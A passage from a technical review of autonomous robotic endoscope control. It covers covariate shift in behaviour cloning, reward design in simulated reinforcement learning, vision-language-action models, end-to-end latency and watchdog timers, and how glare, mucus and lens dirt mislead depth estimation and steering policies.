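An expert mostly keeps the lumen in view, so a policy trained on expert demonstrations learns mostly from images taken with the camera well placed. If the policy turns slightly too far, the next image shows the lumen near the edge. This view is rarer in the recordings, so the policy's next command is less reliable. A few more poor commands may leave the lens against the wall, where the expert seldom went and the policy had few examples to learn from. This is covariate shift, a form of distribution shift that the policy causes through its own movements.

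Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε on the expert's own images, then over T steps it can make up to

T²ε

mistakes when it drives by itself. The reason is that a mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and each one can spoil up to T later decisions. A one-minute run at 15 decisions a second has 900 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, we would expect about one mistake if errors had no effect on later images. In the worst case, the expected number is 810, which means the policy is wrong for most of the run.

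Few real tasks are as severe as this worst case. If the policy can return within a few steps to views like those in its training data, the effect of a mistake stays small. This is often possible in the colon, but a lens pressed flat against the wall is much closer to the worst case.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which lets the partly trained policy drive and records the images it reaches. An expert labels each image with the command they would have given, and the developers retrain the policy on the old and new data together. The upper bound on mistakes can then grow in proportion to T, the number of steps, instead of T². With an endoscope, this means letting an unfinished policy make mistakes, which is acceptable in a phantom or excised tissue but not in a patient. ColoACT's developers took the simpler precaution of including recoveries and obstructed views in their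 demonstrations.

Earlier work showed that when robots move continuously, errors can grow even faster than T²ε, increasing exponentially with the length of the run. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long action chunks prevent this, provided the robot and its surroundings are stable, meaning that a small displacement fades away if the commands stay the same. One explanation is that a policy that reacts to every image also reacts to its own errors and can amplify them, which it can't do during a chunk.

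Where the system is unstable, chunking offers no such protection. Zhang and colleagues show that adding small random disturbances to the expert's commands during recording helps instead, because the data then include slight deviations and their corrections. They tested this on standard robot-learning benchmarks, such as simulated walking robots, not on endoscopes. A colonoscope shaft that has begun to bow into a loop looks like an unstable system, because continued pushing makes the loop bigger. Chunking therefore probably won't protect a robot that pushes a standard colonoscope from behind once a loop starts to form, when protection is most needed. ColoACT's robot largely avoids this problem because it pulls itself along.

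Covariate shift is also why a policy's accuracy on recorded images does not reliably predict how well it will control the endoscope. Adding the depth map to ColoACT reduced its average error in predicting the expert's path on recorded data by only 8%, but raised its success rate in straight sections from 35.4% to 58.3%. A modest gain in accuracy can matter a great deal if it comes on images where one mistake would lead to more.

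### Reinforcement learning in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error. It tries a movement, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes to favour movements that bring higher rewards. This takes far too many attempts to do in a patient or even a pig colon, so developers usually train the policy in a simulator.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Follow-the-Leader Robotic Endoscopic Navigation via Synthetic Data*, Gao, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a robot whose body is designed to follow the path of its tip. If the design works, keeping the tip off the colon wall keeps the whole robot off it. They built three virtual colons and trained the policy in one. Of the other two, one had more complex bends and the other had a different surface texture.

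A separate network estimates depth from the image, and the software uses the depth to pick a point to steer towards. The policy receives the position of this point as its observation instead of the image. Like Lazo and colleagues, Gao and colleagues noticed that steering towards the deepest point makes the robot turn too early at bends and hit the wall. They therefore divided the depth values into 20 levels and tried steering towards different ones. The centre of the eighth level worked best, so they used that point. The policy can bend the tip in two directions and move it forwards or backwards. A separate rule stops the forward motion if the point is too far from the image centre.

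The reward at each step is the sum of five terms:

reward = distance + direction + success + step + stability

The distance term is largest when the point is in the middle of the image, and the direction term is positive when the tip turns towards it. The success term adds 300 whenever the point is close enough to the centre. The reward falls by 0.015 for each step without success, and by another 0.5 if at least five of the policy's recent rewards were zero or negative. Training took about 1.5 million steps with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

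None of these reward terms measures contact with the wall. The policy earns its reward for keeping a point in the middle of the image, and the bonus of 300 is much larger than the other terms. The robot avoids the wall only to the extent that centring the point keeps it away. If the depth network puts the point in the wrong place, the policy can earn a high reward while driving the robot into tissue.

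In the virtual colon with more complex bends, the policy scored 0.94 for safety, and the best of three earlier methods scored 0.73. Those methods included constrained reinforcement learning, which builds safety limits into training, and HI-PPO, which uses human interventions. The score is supposed to combine the collision rate with the length of the path. But the published formula would give at most about 0.6 to a robot that followed the whole centreline without a collision, so it can't give 0.94 for a complete run. The scores may still rank the methods correctly, but they don't show how often the robot hit the wall.

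Because the policy trains on the results of its own actions, it practises recovering from its own errors, but only in conditions the simulator includes. Gao and colleagues have built a physical robot but did all their tests in simulation. They did not model the greasy film inside the bowel, whose reflections could mislead the depth network, and they list signal delay among the problems still to solve. A real shaft might also fail to follow the tip exactly and press on the wall at a bend, out of the camera's view.

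### Vision-language-action models

Developers build a vision-language-action model by taking a general model that connects images with words and training it to output movements as well. They hope that the general training will make up for the shortage of endoscopic recordings, and that a clinician will be able to change the robot's task with a written instruction.

*EndoVLA* (Ng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a general model with 7 billion parameters to steer a motorised Olympus endoscope. The model receives one image and an instruction, such as to follow a polyp. It can draw a box around the target, and it chooses one of five actions: bending the tip diagonally in one of four directions, or stopping. The motors only bend the tip, so EndoVLA can aim the camera but can't move the endoscope through the organ.

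The training data were about 6,000 images from two stomach phantoms. An object-detection program found the target in each image, and the target's position determined the action label. If the polyp was in the upper right, for example, the label was "bend to the upper right." People then removed the images with wrong labels.

The model first learned to reproduce the boxes and actions in the data through supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it then produced several answers for each image and received points for a box that overlapped the correct one, for the correct action and for the correct format. Unlike Gao and colleagues' trial and error, this stage scored answers against labels for recorded images, so the model was never exposed to the results of its own movements.

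Ng and colleagues tested three tasks on the robot. In 30 trials each with a polyp and an abnormal patch of tissue, the model always moved the camera closer to the target. It also centred the target every time when it had to draw a box, but in only 63% of polyp trials and 57% of abnormal patch trials when it had to name an action directly. The third task was to follow a ring of markers like those that guide a surgeon cutting around a lesion. The model followed an average of two-thirds of the ring, but completed it in only one of ten trials.

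The ring task shows that accuracy on single images can differ greatly from success on a whole task. On recorded images of the ring, the model chose the correct action 89.7% of the time. If each decision were independent, the chance of getting 20 in a row right would be about 11%. One wrong action doesn't necessarily ruin a run, but the model handles each image separately, so it has no memory of where it was on the ring, and it sometimes went round in the wrong direction.

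The model also cannot detect when its target has left the view. It keeps sending movement commands, and Ng and colleagues warn that it may "fail silently". The phantoms were clean, so training included no blood, smoke, mucus or moving tissue. The model did follow pieces of fruit and printed letters that were not in its endoscopic training data. This suggests that the general training helps with unfamiliar objects, but it is weak evidence that the model would work with blood on the lens.

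Later models address some of these gaps. *BiliVLA* (2026) navigates the bile ducts and backs away from wall contact, and *EndoWAM* (2026) uses a model that predicts how the view will change. *EndoVLA-OOV* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier images as well as the current one to find targets outside the view. It found the target in 28 of 30 trials in excised tissue, using a different robot from the one in its training data. In a separate comparison, increasing the training data from 312 to 1,050 recorded runs raised the success rate from 40% to 90% with the same model.

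Tabassum, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *StenoVLA-3D*, built a model that steers through narrowed sections of the oesophagus and colon. It succeeded in 88.9% of trials in an oesophagus phantom and 77.8% in a colon phantom, compared with 50.0% and 55.6% for a version of EndoVLA that they adapted to the task. But they had collected the training data in the same phantoms. When they changed the surface texture, which is just one of the many ways real patients differ, success fell to 55.6% and 50.0%.

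They also tested a version of their model that estimates depth differently. It matched the recorded actions slightly more often than the main version (84.7% against 83.4%) but succeeded in only 63.9% and 52.8% of the trials with the robot. Some of that gap may come from their strict definition of success, which also requires the model to write a correct report of what it saw. Even so, a developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy on recorded actions would have picked the one that did worse on the robot.

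### Smooth motion is not the same as correct motion

Several of these studies report how smoothly the robot moves. Jerky steering blurs the image, wears out the motors and may irritate the tissue. But smooth motion can still be unsafe, because a robot that pushes steadily into the wall has almost no jerk.

In ColoACT's results, smoother motion was only loosely connected to success. Chunking and averaging cut jerk in curved sections by a factor of 13 compared with plain behaviour cloning, but the number of successful runs rose only from 23 to 29 out of 40. The colour-only version used the same chunking and averaging but succeeded in just 10 runs, fewer than plain behaviour cloning, because its inputs were worse.

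Averaging can turn good predictions into a bad command. If a fold lies straight ahead, the robot might be able to pass it on either side. But if half the predictions turn left at 0.5 and half turn right at 0.5, the average is zero and the robot drives into the fold. ColoACT's chunks come from a single policy given similar images, so they will usually be similar. They are most likely to differ when the view is changing quickly or is hard to interpret.

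The robot sometimes needs to respond abruptly. Suppose ColoACT is moving forward at full speed when the lens touches the wall, and the policy immediately starts to predict a speed of zero. The average still includes 15 older predictions of full speed, so the commanded speed falls by only one-sixteenth of full speed at each step and takes about a second to reach zero. The commands during that second add up to the distance the robot would travel in half a second at full speed. A stop command that bypasses the average would avoid this. ColoACT's robot has an emergency-stop button that cuts the motors at once, but a person has to press it.

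## How inference delay affects control

ColoACT's averaging can delay a stop by a second, and the camera, computer and motors add further delay. The endoscope keeps moving during this time. How far it travels before it responds, and how sharply it can steer without swinging from side to side, depend on the end-to-end delay, not just inference latency.

### Where the time goes

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured the delays in a two-armed robot that folds clothes under the control of a vision-language-action model. To find the camera's delay, they pointed it at a screen showing a running time code and compared the code in each picture with the time the picture reached the computer. To find the motors' delay, they commanded the joints to move in a steady rhythm and measured the lag between the commands and the movement. The table's figure for communication comes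 from a similar robot described in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025). That robot's model ran on a separate computer, connected by cable.

| Stage | What happens | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The camera captures the scene and time-stamps the picture | 17.7 ms |
| Image transfer | The picture travels from the camera to the computer | 32.8 ms |
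| Inference | The policy computes commands | 61.6 ms |
| Communication | Images and commands pass between computers | 7 to 21 ms |
| Motor response | The robot starts to follow the command | 15.3 ms |

Without communication, the total is about 127 ms, and inference makes up just under half of it. Wu and colleagues then made inference 2.8 times as fast, cutting it to 22.0 ms, but this reduced the total by only 31%, to 88 ms.

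The motors probably account for more of the delay in an endoscope than in a robot arm, because the shaft has slack. A remotely driven car may be a better comparison. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) found that the camera and the steering mechanism accounted for nearly 400 of the 500 ms between a driver's action and its visible result, so a faster neural network would hardly have helped.

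Published figures for "inference delay" often leave these parts out. For example, *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) measures the time from when the software has an image to when the commands are ready, and excludes the camera's delay for simplicity. A robot that copes with 200 ms of inference delay in such a study is therefore coping with a longer total delay.

### Frequent commands, old images

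Control frequency is the number of commands the motors receive per second. It doesn't measure the age of the image each command is based on, so a robot can send commands often and still act on old images. Similarly, a live television broadcast can show 50 pictures a second and still run several seconds behind the event.

In *EndoLIFT*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an endoscope robot whose motor loop runs 20 times a second. The policy predicts 32 actions from one image, and the robot executes up to eight of them before the policy uses a new image. At one action per cycle, eight actions take 0.4 seconds. The motors receive a new command every 0.05 seconds, but by the end of the eighth action, the image used to predict it is 0.4 seconds old plus the time the policy took to compute.

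A safety limit has to cover the longest possible delay, not just the average. An external monitor can switch the robot's instruction from advancing to retracting, which cancels any actions still waiting. The retract command followed the switch after 54 ms on average, but took up to 224 ms. At ACRS's forward speed of 6.5 mm per second, the scope would travel 0.35 mm during the average delay and 1.5 mm during the longest one measured. A short series of tests may not capture the longest delay that can occur.

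Engineers call variation in the delay "jitter." Software can compensate for a constant delay by aiming ahead, but if the delay keeps changing, it will aim too far ahead at some moments and not far enough at others.

### How far the endoscope moves between decisions

Between policy decisions, the endoscope travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the interval. Every row of the table uses ACRS's speed. The top row uses ACRS's own cycle, and the other two use the decision rates of two larger models.

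| Time between decisions | Distance per decision | Distance since the image, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (20 Hz) | 0.3 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 0.13 s (7.5 Hz) | 0.9 mm | 1.7 mm |
| 0.91 s (1.1 Hz) | 5.9 mm | 11.8 mm |

The last column is twice the middle one because each image is two cycles old by the time the command based on it is replaced. This assumes that the policy computes for the whole cycle and then immediately takes the next image, so each command reaches the motors one cycle after its image and stays in force for another. At 1.1 decisions a second, the scope could advance 11.8 mm, almost its own width, before a newer image affects its motion. If the lumen bends within that distance, the robot reaches the wall before it can respond. Camera and motor delays would add to all these figures.

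### A video-prediction model as a policy

The two slower rates come from *EndoWAM*, which turns a video-prediction model into a policy for endoscopes. A model that can predict how the view will change should have learned something about how the scope and the tissue move. But predicting video is slow because the model starts with random noise in place of the future frames and removes the noise in repeated passes until a plausible clip remains. An earlier model, Cosmos Policy, goes through these passes before it produces any commands.

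EndoWAM makes only one pass through its network and does not finish generating the video. A smaller network converts the output of an intermediate layer into a chunk of commands for advancing, retracting and bending the scope. During training, another network had to reconstruct the part of the future frames that contained the target, such as the opening of a duct. This trained the shared layers to represent where the target was heading. The developers remove this extra network before use, so it adds no delay.

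On the same graphics card, EndoWAM made 7.5 decisions a second and Cosmos Policy made 1.1. EndoWAM was trained on 515 recorded runs through phantoms of the ureter, the oesophagus and the route to the bile duct, plus copies rotated in steps of 45 degrees.

The developers then ran each policy 32 times per phantom, starting from camera rotations that were not in the training data. A run succeeded if the scope reached the target and kept it in view until the end. EndoWAM succeeded in 77 of 96 runs (80.2%), while the best of five other policies succeeded in 27.1%. EndoWAM's success rate was above 90% in the ureter and on the bile-duct route but only 56.3% in the oesophagus. All five other policies also did worst there.

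These results don't show that the extra speed caused the success. Cosmos Policy is missing from the success comparison, so nobody knows how it would have done at 1.1 decisions a second. Two of the policies in the comparison were faster than EndoWAM and did much worse:

| Policy | Decisions per second | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3AE | 12.1 | 17.7% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 8.9 | 27.1% |
| EndoWAM | 7.5 | 80.2% |
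| Cosmos Policy | 1.1 | Not tested |

When the developers left out the target-reconstruction training, which doesn't affect speed in use, success fell from 80.2% to 37.5%. When they left out the rotated copies, it fell to 28.1%. What the policy had learned mattered more than small differences in speed. To test the effect of speed directly, developers could deliberately slow one policy down, preferably in moving tissue, because delay matters less in a phantom that doesn't breathe or contract.

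### Why delay forces gentler steering

Delay also limits how strongly the robot can correct its direction. The visual-servoing rule treated each image as current. With an end-to-end delay of τ seconds, the controller instead responds to the lumen's offset from the image centre as it was τ seconds ago:

x′(t) = −K x(t − τ)

Here x is the offset, x′ is its rate of change, and K is the gain, written λ in the earlier rule. When the lumen reaches the centre of the image, the controller is still responding to an older image in which the lumen was off to one side, so the tip keeps turning and overshoots. If K is large enough, each overshoot is bigger than the last.

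To find the limit, suppose the offset swings steadily from side to side, neither growing nor shrinking, so that x(t) = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives:

−ω sin(ωt) = −K cos(ωt − ωτ)

The two sides match at every moment if ω = K and ωτ = π/2, because cos(ωt − π/2) equals sin(ωt). A steady swing therefore occurs when Kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die away below that value and grow above it. The controller avoids overshooting only if Kτ is no more than 1/e, or about 0.37.

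The delays in the next table are one decision cycle each, so a real robot's limits would be lower.

| Delay τ | Swings grow if K exceeds | No overshoot if K is at most | Fastest initial correction of a 100-pixel offset without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 31 per second | 7.4 per second | 740 pixels per second |
| 0.13 s | 12 per second | 2.8 per second | 280 pixels per second |
| 0.91 s | 1.7 per second | 0.4 per second | 40 pixels per second |

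A controller with a gain of 2 would centre the lumen without overshooting at a delay of 0.13 seconds. At 0.91 seconds, the same controller would make the scope swing further and further from side to side. The engineer would have to cut the gain to 0.4 to avoid overshoot. The scope would then turn more slowly, so it would also have to advance more slowly to get round the same bend.

The equation simplifies an endoscope's behavior considerably, assuming a constant delay and a tip that responds in exact proportion to the command. In a real shaft, the motor has to take up slack each time it reverses, which can keep the tip swinging even at a low gain. The equation also leaves out forward motion, breathing and the bowel wall. In a patient, growing swings would eventually make the tip hit the wall, which would limit their size.

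A learned policy doesn't have a single gain either. It may react strongly to one image and weakly to a similar one, so its limit can't be calculated this way. Developers can instead add delay and watch for oscillation. Black and colleagues did this with two-armed robots performing household tasks. When they added 100 ms, the versions that averaged overlapping action chunks oscillated enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. ColoACT averages its chunks in a similar way. It may not behave like those robots, because it uses a different network on a much slower machine, but the result is a good reason to test it with added delay.

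### How much delay surgeons tolerate

Surgeons who operate robots remotely face the same problem, and there is more evidence about them than about learned policies. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 people with different levels of surgical experience performed four tasks with added delays of up to 300 ms. With delays of up to 100 ms, experienced robotic surgeons did at least as well as people with no robotic experience did without a delay. This is a lenient standard for acceptable delay, because experts could perform worse than usual and still outperform beginners. Tasks already took significantly longer at 70 ms than with no delay.

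In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, Ichihara and Miura (2025) analysed the errors and brain activity of seven students with no surgical experience as they stitched a virtual bowel. Stitching errors increased as the delay rose from 0 to 100 ms, but the brain activity linked to the dominant hand didn't change, which the researchers took to mean that the students hadn't noticed any loss of control. Beyond about 150 ms, that activity changed and the errors stopped increasing. Many students had begun to make a small movement, wait for the picture to catch up and then move again. They stayed accurate but took longer. Because the study had seven participants and measured awareness indirectly, the 150 ms threshold is only a rough guide.

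Surgeons have completed real operations at a wide range of delays. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, randomly assigned 72 patients to remote or local robotic surgery on the kidney or prostate. Remote surgery was no less successful, within a margin of 10 percentage points. Network delays averaged 20 to 48 ms, and a local surgeon could take over at a second console. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports four operations between Asia and the Middle East at an average delay of 164 ms. *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* reports surgery inside the eye at an average delay of 429 ms.

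The eye surgeons' 429 ms includes the robot's mechanical response and the video processing, whereas the urology figures cover only the network, so the eye surgeons may not have tolerated ten times as much delay as the urologists. The difference can be large. In a field test reported in *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan*, the network took 4 ms, but the picture took 92 ms to get from the camera to the surgeon's screen.

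In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) conclude from the research that delays under 200 ms are ideal, delays of 200 to 320 ms may be manageable, and precision drops substantially at 500 to 700 ms. They also argue that clinical claims go beyond the evidence, which seems right given how differently the studies measure delay.

### Why these limits don't apply to a policy

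People tolerate delay partly by changing how they work. Ichihara and Miura's students paused between movements. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot drove significantly slower once the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms. A policy trained at one delay and run at another will issue the same commands at the same pace unless its developers have trained or programmed it to slow down. A policy that receives only the current image, as EndoVLA does, cannot detect that the delay has changed.

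Some bronchoscopy developers have designed their robots to pause between commands. The robot in *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (2026) waits three seconds after each command so that it has stopped moving before the next one.

A policy could also tolerate more delay than a surgeon in some respects. The delays in these studies add to a person's visual reaction time of roughly 200 ms. A policy that computes a command in 60 ms leaves more room for delay elsewhere in the control loop.

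Delay when a person controls the robot can also affect a policy through its training data. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), people controlling a simulated robot arm through a delay overshot the target, waited for the picture to update and then reversed. Delay mattered most in fine tasks. A policy trained on recordings like these could learn to overshoot and reverse, even on a robot with no noticeable delay.

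Most of the surgical studies also used rigid instruments, which follow the surgeon's hand more closely than an endoscope's tip does. The delay limit for a policy therefore has to come from testing that policy on the endoscope it will control.

### Reducing the delay, or its effects

A smaller or faster model shortens the delay but is usually less accurate. Wu and colleagues' model generated commands by removing noise in ten steps. They retrained it to use two, which made it slightly worse at folding clothes. Inference became 2.8 times as fast rather than five times because reading the images and instruction takes about 12 ms, judging by their timings, regardless of the number of steps. A large model can remain slow even after careful tuning. Black and colleagues cite a 7-billion-parameter model that still needed 321 ms, during which a scope at ACRS's speed moves 2.1 mm.

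Developers can also split the work between two controllers. A large, slow model might choose which opening to enter, while a small, fast one keeps that opening centred. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) uses a version of this idea in which a light network adjusts the large model's commands at every control step, based on the newest image. The small controller needs its own training, and its size limits what it can do. It may also steer precisely towards an opening that the slow model would no longer choose.

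With asynchronous inference, the robot executes one chunk of commands while the policy computes the next, so it doesn't have to stop between chunks. Joining the chunks is difficult, however. Black and colleagues' robots execute a command every 20 ms, and a new chunk takes about six steps to arrive, so its first six commands are for moments that have already passed. If the robot jumps to the seventh, it may lurch, because the new chunk may follow a different plan from the old one.

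Their method, real-time chunking, fixes the first six commands of the new chunk to the ones the robot is already executing, then generates the rest to follow smoothly. They tested it on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match. It worked as well with 200 ms of added delay as with none, while a robot that stopped to compute became steadily slower as the delay grew. The method increased the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms. A later variant avoids this increase by simulating delays during training, as *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains, but developers then have to retrain the policy.

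A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly, which *FASTER* (2026) says developers often overlook. In Black and colleagues' tests on real robots, the policy took a new image about every half second. If something happened just after it took one, the robot would respond about 0.6 seconds later, once the policy had taken the next image and computed a new chunk. An endoscope moving at ACRS's speed would travel 4 mm in that time. Taking images more often shortens the wait but requires more computation.

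Another approach is to predict where the robot will be when a command takes effect. *VLASH* (2025) does this by taking the robot's last known position and adding the commands already sent. This suits an arm whose joints reliably follow motor commands. It is less reliable in a colonoscope, where a push may enlarge a loop in the shaft instead of moving the tip. The prediction would be least accurate during this looping, which is also when the risk to the patient is highest.

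Prediction can still help when the model is good. In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, operators saw a simulated view of the robot that ran ahead of the delayed video. At a delay of 900 ms, they tore the tissue in 3 of 15 stitches with the simulation and 7 of 15 without it. Even the lower rate is far too high for a patient.

Slower movement is the simplest remedy, because halving the speed halves the distance travelled during any delay. Robots controlled by surgeons can do something similar by scaling down the surgeon's hand movements, so that the instrument moves less than the hand. *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (Lim, Richter and colleagues, 2025) found that the best scaling depended on both the delay and the surgeon.

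Slowing the scope to compensate for inference delay lengthens the procedure. At 6.5 mm per second, a scope would cover a colon 1.5 m long in just under four minutes if it never stopped. A policy making 1.1 decisions a second would have to slow to 0.36 mm per second to travel as little per decision as ACRS does, and would take 70 minutes to cover the same distance. Slowing the scope also doesn't compensate for tissue that moves by itself, as the bowel does with each breath.

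### Discarding expired commands

Computers occasionally freeze and cables come loose. A watchdog timer limits the consequences by stopping the motors if no valid command arrives in time. Each command carries the time at which the camera took the image it is based on, and the motor controller discards the command if that image is too old. These checks have to run separately from the policy so that they still work if the policy's computer crashes.

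The timer must start when the camera takes the image. If it started when the policy issued the command, a policy working through a backlog of old images would produce commands that appear new. Even the camera's time stamp can be slightly late, and on Wu and colleagues' robot the delay was 17.7 ms.

The time limit on commands can be calculated from the distance the scope may safely travel without new information. If that distance is a hypothetical 2 mm and the scope moves at 6.5 mm per second, commands should expire after about 0.3 seconds. A policy running at 7.5 decisions per second would just stay within the limit, not counting camera and motor delays. At 1.1 decisions per second, every command would expire before it reached the motors.

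A stricter limit causes more false alarms. If delays followed a bell curve and the limit were two standard deviations above the average, the watchdog would reject about one command in 44, or one every six seconds at 7.5 commands a second. The robot could stop only after several rejections in a row, but it would travel further on old information with each one it ignored.

No published standard gives a figure for the maximum delay. The closest guidance is for remote surgery. *Expert Consensus-Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic-Assisted Surgery and Procedures* (Wang, Buehler and colleagues, 2025) says that the robot should end the session when the network stops detecting communication between the surgeon's console and the robot. It requires fail-safe mechanisms but leaves the permitted delay to be set for each type of procedure, and it excludes autonomous robots.

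Ending a session is also easier when a surgical team is beside the patient and the instruments stay in place. A stopped endoscope may still have a loop in its shaft, so its watchdog needs a safe response as well as a time limit. Depending on the scope's position, that response might be to release the tension in the bending cables or to call a clinician to withdraw the scope by hand. The watchdog also checks only the age of the image, so it will pass a command computed promptly from an image taken through a fluid-covered lens.

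## How a degraded image misleads the policy

A watchdog timer can reject an old image, but it doesn't check whether a new one is usable. The bowel and airways are wet, dirty and moving, and the lens is often only millimetres from the wall. A policy will therefore sometimes have to steer from images that are partly or wholly unusable, and its mistakes will depend on what information those images have lost.

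### What each fault hides

In *C3VDv2*, Golhar, Galeano Fretes and colleagues (2026) filmed silicone models of the colon with a hospital colonoscope and recreated most of the common image faults. They made imitation stool from peanut butter, applesauce and yellow pigment, and an experienced gastroenterologist checked that it looked realistic.

Glare is the endoscope's light reflecting off the wet lining. The brightest spots saturate the camera, so it records no colour or texture there. In 26 videos from real patients, Golhar and colleagues found that glare covered about 2% of the average frame, spread over about 90 separate spots. The spots shift as the camera moves, so software that tracks points from frame to frame can misjudge the robot's motion. A depth network's output may also show a bump where there is only glare, causing the policy to steer around a fold that doesn't exist.

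Bubbles hide whatever is behind them. A large bubble also has a round, dark outline rather like a distant lumen, so a policy could steer towards the bubble.

A thin strand of translucent mucus blurs and distorts the view, while a pool of it covers the folds beneath with a smooth surface. The policy is then likely to mistakenly keep advancing the endoscope into a fold under that surface.

Blood absorbs light, so a pool of it looks dark. A controller that steers towards the darkest region could head straight for the bleeding.

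Stool is opaque and has its own shape, so a lump of it on the wall can look like a fold, and the policy may steer the tip away from an open passage. If the policy drives the tip into the stool instead, the lens gets dirty.

Dirt on the lens blocks the same part of every frame wherever the tip points, so the policy's errors tend to go in the same direction. If mucus covers the left half of the image, for example, the policy may keep turning right. Kume and colleagues excluded 15 of their runs because of gel on the lens.

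Motion blur smears the edges of folds when the tip moves quickly. The policy therefore loses detail during sharp turns, when it needs to see where to stop, and may overshoot. *Learning dissection trajectories from expert surgical videos via imitation learning* (2025) used 593 blurred frames to test several networks that predict the path of a surgeon's cut, and all of them became less accurate.

Darkness removes detail far from the light. A shadow behind a fold can then look like the open lumen, and the policy may steer into a dead end.

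When the endoscope's tip touches the wall, the image has almost no edges or texture, and it doesn't show which way the lumen lies or how hard the tip is pressing. The policy can only guess which way to bend the tip, and a forward command is the most dangerous response.

### Images that look usable but mislead

A uniformly red frame is useless, and fairly simple software can recognise it. Golhar and colleagues suggest flagging any frame in which edges make up less than 1.5% of the pixels. Even in their silicone colons, they had to replace about a tenth of the frames they picked to align the video with the 3D model, because the edges were too few or too unreliable.

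An image that looks normal but leads to a wrong output is more dangerous, because nothing prompts the robot to stop. For example, a depth network outputs a distance for every pixel, including those where the camera recorded only glare or a film of fluid. Suppose the wall is 10 mm away and the network estimates 30 mm. At ACRS's speed of 6.5 mm per second, the scope would hit the wall after about 1.5 seconds, while the estimate would imply more than four seconds of clear travel.

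The depth network that *ColoACT* uses can also smooth away folds where the wall has little texture, so the policy receives a depth map that shows an open passage without the fold.

### Testing depth estimates on poor images

Researchers often test robustness by adding artificial faults to good images in graded steps. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Endoscopic Depth Estimation with Synthetically Corrupted Data* (2024), random bright and dark pixels raised the average relative error in depth from 6.9% to 8.4% at the mildest of five levels, and to 9.3% at the strongest. More than half of the increase occurred at the mildest level, so a network's depth estimates can worsen well before the image looks bad. *EndoDepth* (2024) proposed a single robustness score that combines several measures of error and accuracy.

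A later survey, *Endoscopic Depth Estimation Based on Deep Learning* (2025), warns that scores on clean images may be a poor guide to performance with blood, smoke or a dirty lens. It recommends reporting how far accuracy falls between clean and degraded images.

Depth errors in degraded images are hard to measure because the true depth is often missing where the image is worst. In *Bridging the Ex-Vivo to In-Vivo Gap*, Aich, Ryan and colleagues (2025) graded 551 test images of pig tissue by how much glare they contained. Strong reflections had also stopped the sensor from measuring the true depth at many pixels. In the group with the most glare, only about 20% of pixels had a true depth to compare with, against 53% in the group with the least.

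One depth-estimation network started from a model trained on computer-generated scenes, where the exact depth of shiny and transparent surfaces is known. In the images with the most glare, its squared relative error was 0.325, compared with 0.341 for an earlier network. This is about 5% lower, although the paper's abstract gives an improvement of more than 17%.

The network's error was lower in the group with the most glare (0.325) than in the group with the least (0.424). Glare can't have made the task easier, so the likely explanation is that the score ignores every pixel without a ground-truth depth, which includes most of the glare. A good score on such a test doesn't show that the network handles reflections well.

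Aich and colleagues also estimated the camera's path from video of real sinus operations and compared it with the path a tracking sensor had recorded to within a millimetre. Even after they rescaled and rotated each path to fit as well as possible, the average error was 16.4, apparently in millimetres, which would be more than the width of a colonoscope. Some of the error arose when surgeons pulled the endoscope out of the nose, so poor images don't explain all of it.

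To isolate the effect of debris, Golhar and colleagues used a robot arm to move the camera along the same path through a clean colon and then through the same colon with debris in it. Any difference between a network's results on the two videos comes almost entirely from the debris. However, the "true" depth for the second video is still that of the clean colon. A network would therefore be marked wrong for correctly measuring the distance to a lump of stool and right for guessing the position of the wall behind it. A robot that might run into the stool needs the distance to the stool.

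### Navigating the lung by camera alone

Depth scores don't show whether a robot still reaches its target. A team in Shanghai tested this in *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* by smearing the lens of a robotic bronchoscope. The robot has no position sensor and steers using only its camera and a CT scan taken beforehand. Software uses the scan to plan a route and draw pictures of what the camera should see along the way. The robot tries to match its live view to each picture in turn.

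Three components choose the movements:

- The fast controller is a neural network that learned from experts' commands. It compares the live image with the next picture and picks one of seven commands: advance or retreat by 2 mm, bend by 9 degrees in one of four directions, or switch to the next picture. This takes about 6 milliseconds.
- The slow strategic module gives advice from two sources. One is a list of movements calculated from the planned route, which doesn't use the live image. The other is Gemini 3 Flash, a general image-and-language model, which the robot consults at the second-to-last fork. Each call takes about 42 seconds, and the robot holds still while it waits.
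- The world model is a network that predicts what the camera would show after a given command. It settles some of the conflicts between the other two.

The fast controller ranks all seven commands. The robot follows the command suggested by the planned route only if it ranks in the top three, and the one suggested by Gemini if it ranks in the top five. If Gemini's choice is in the bottom two, the world model predicts the view after each competing command, and the robot picks the command whose predicted view best matches the target picture.

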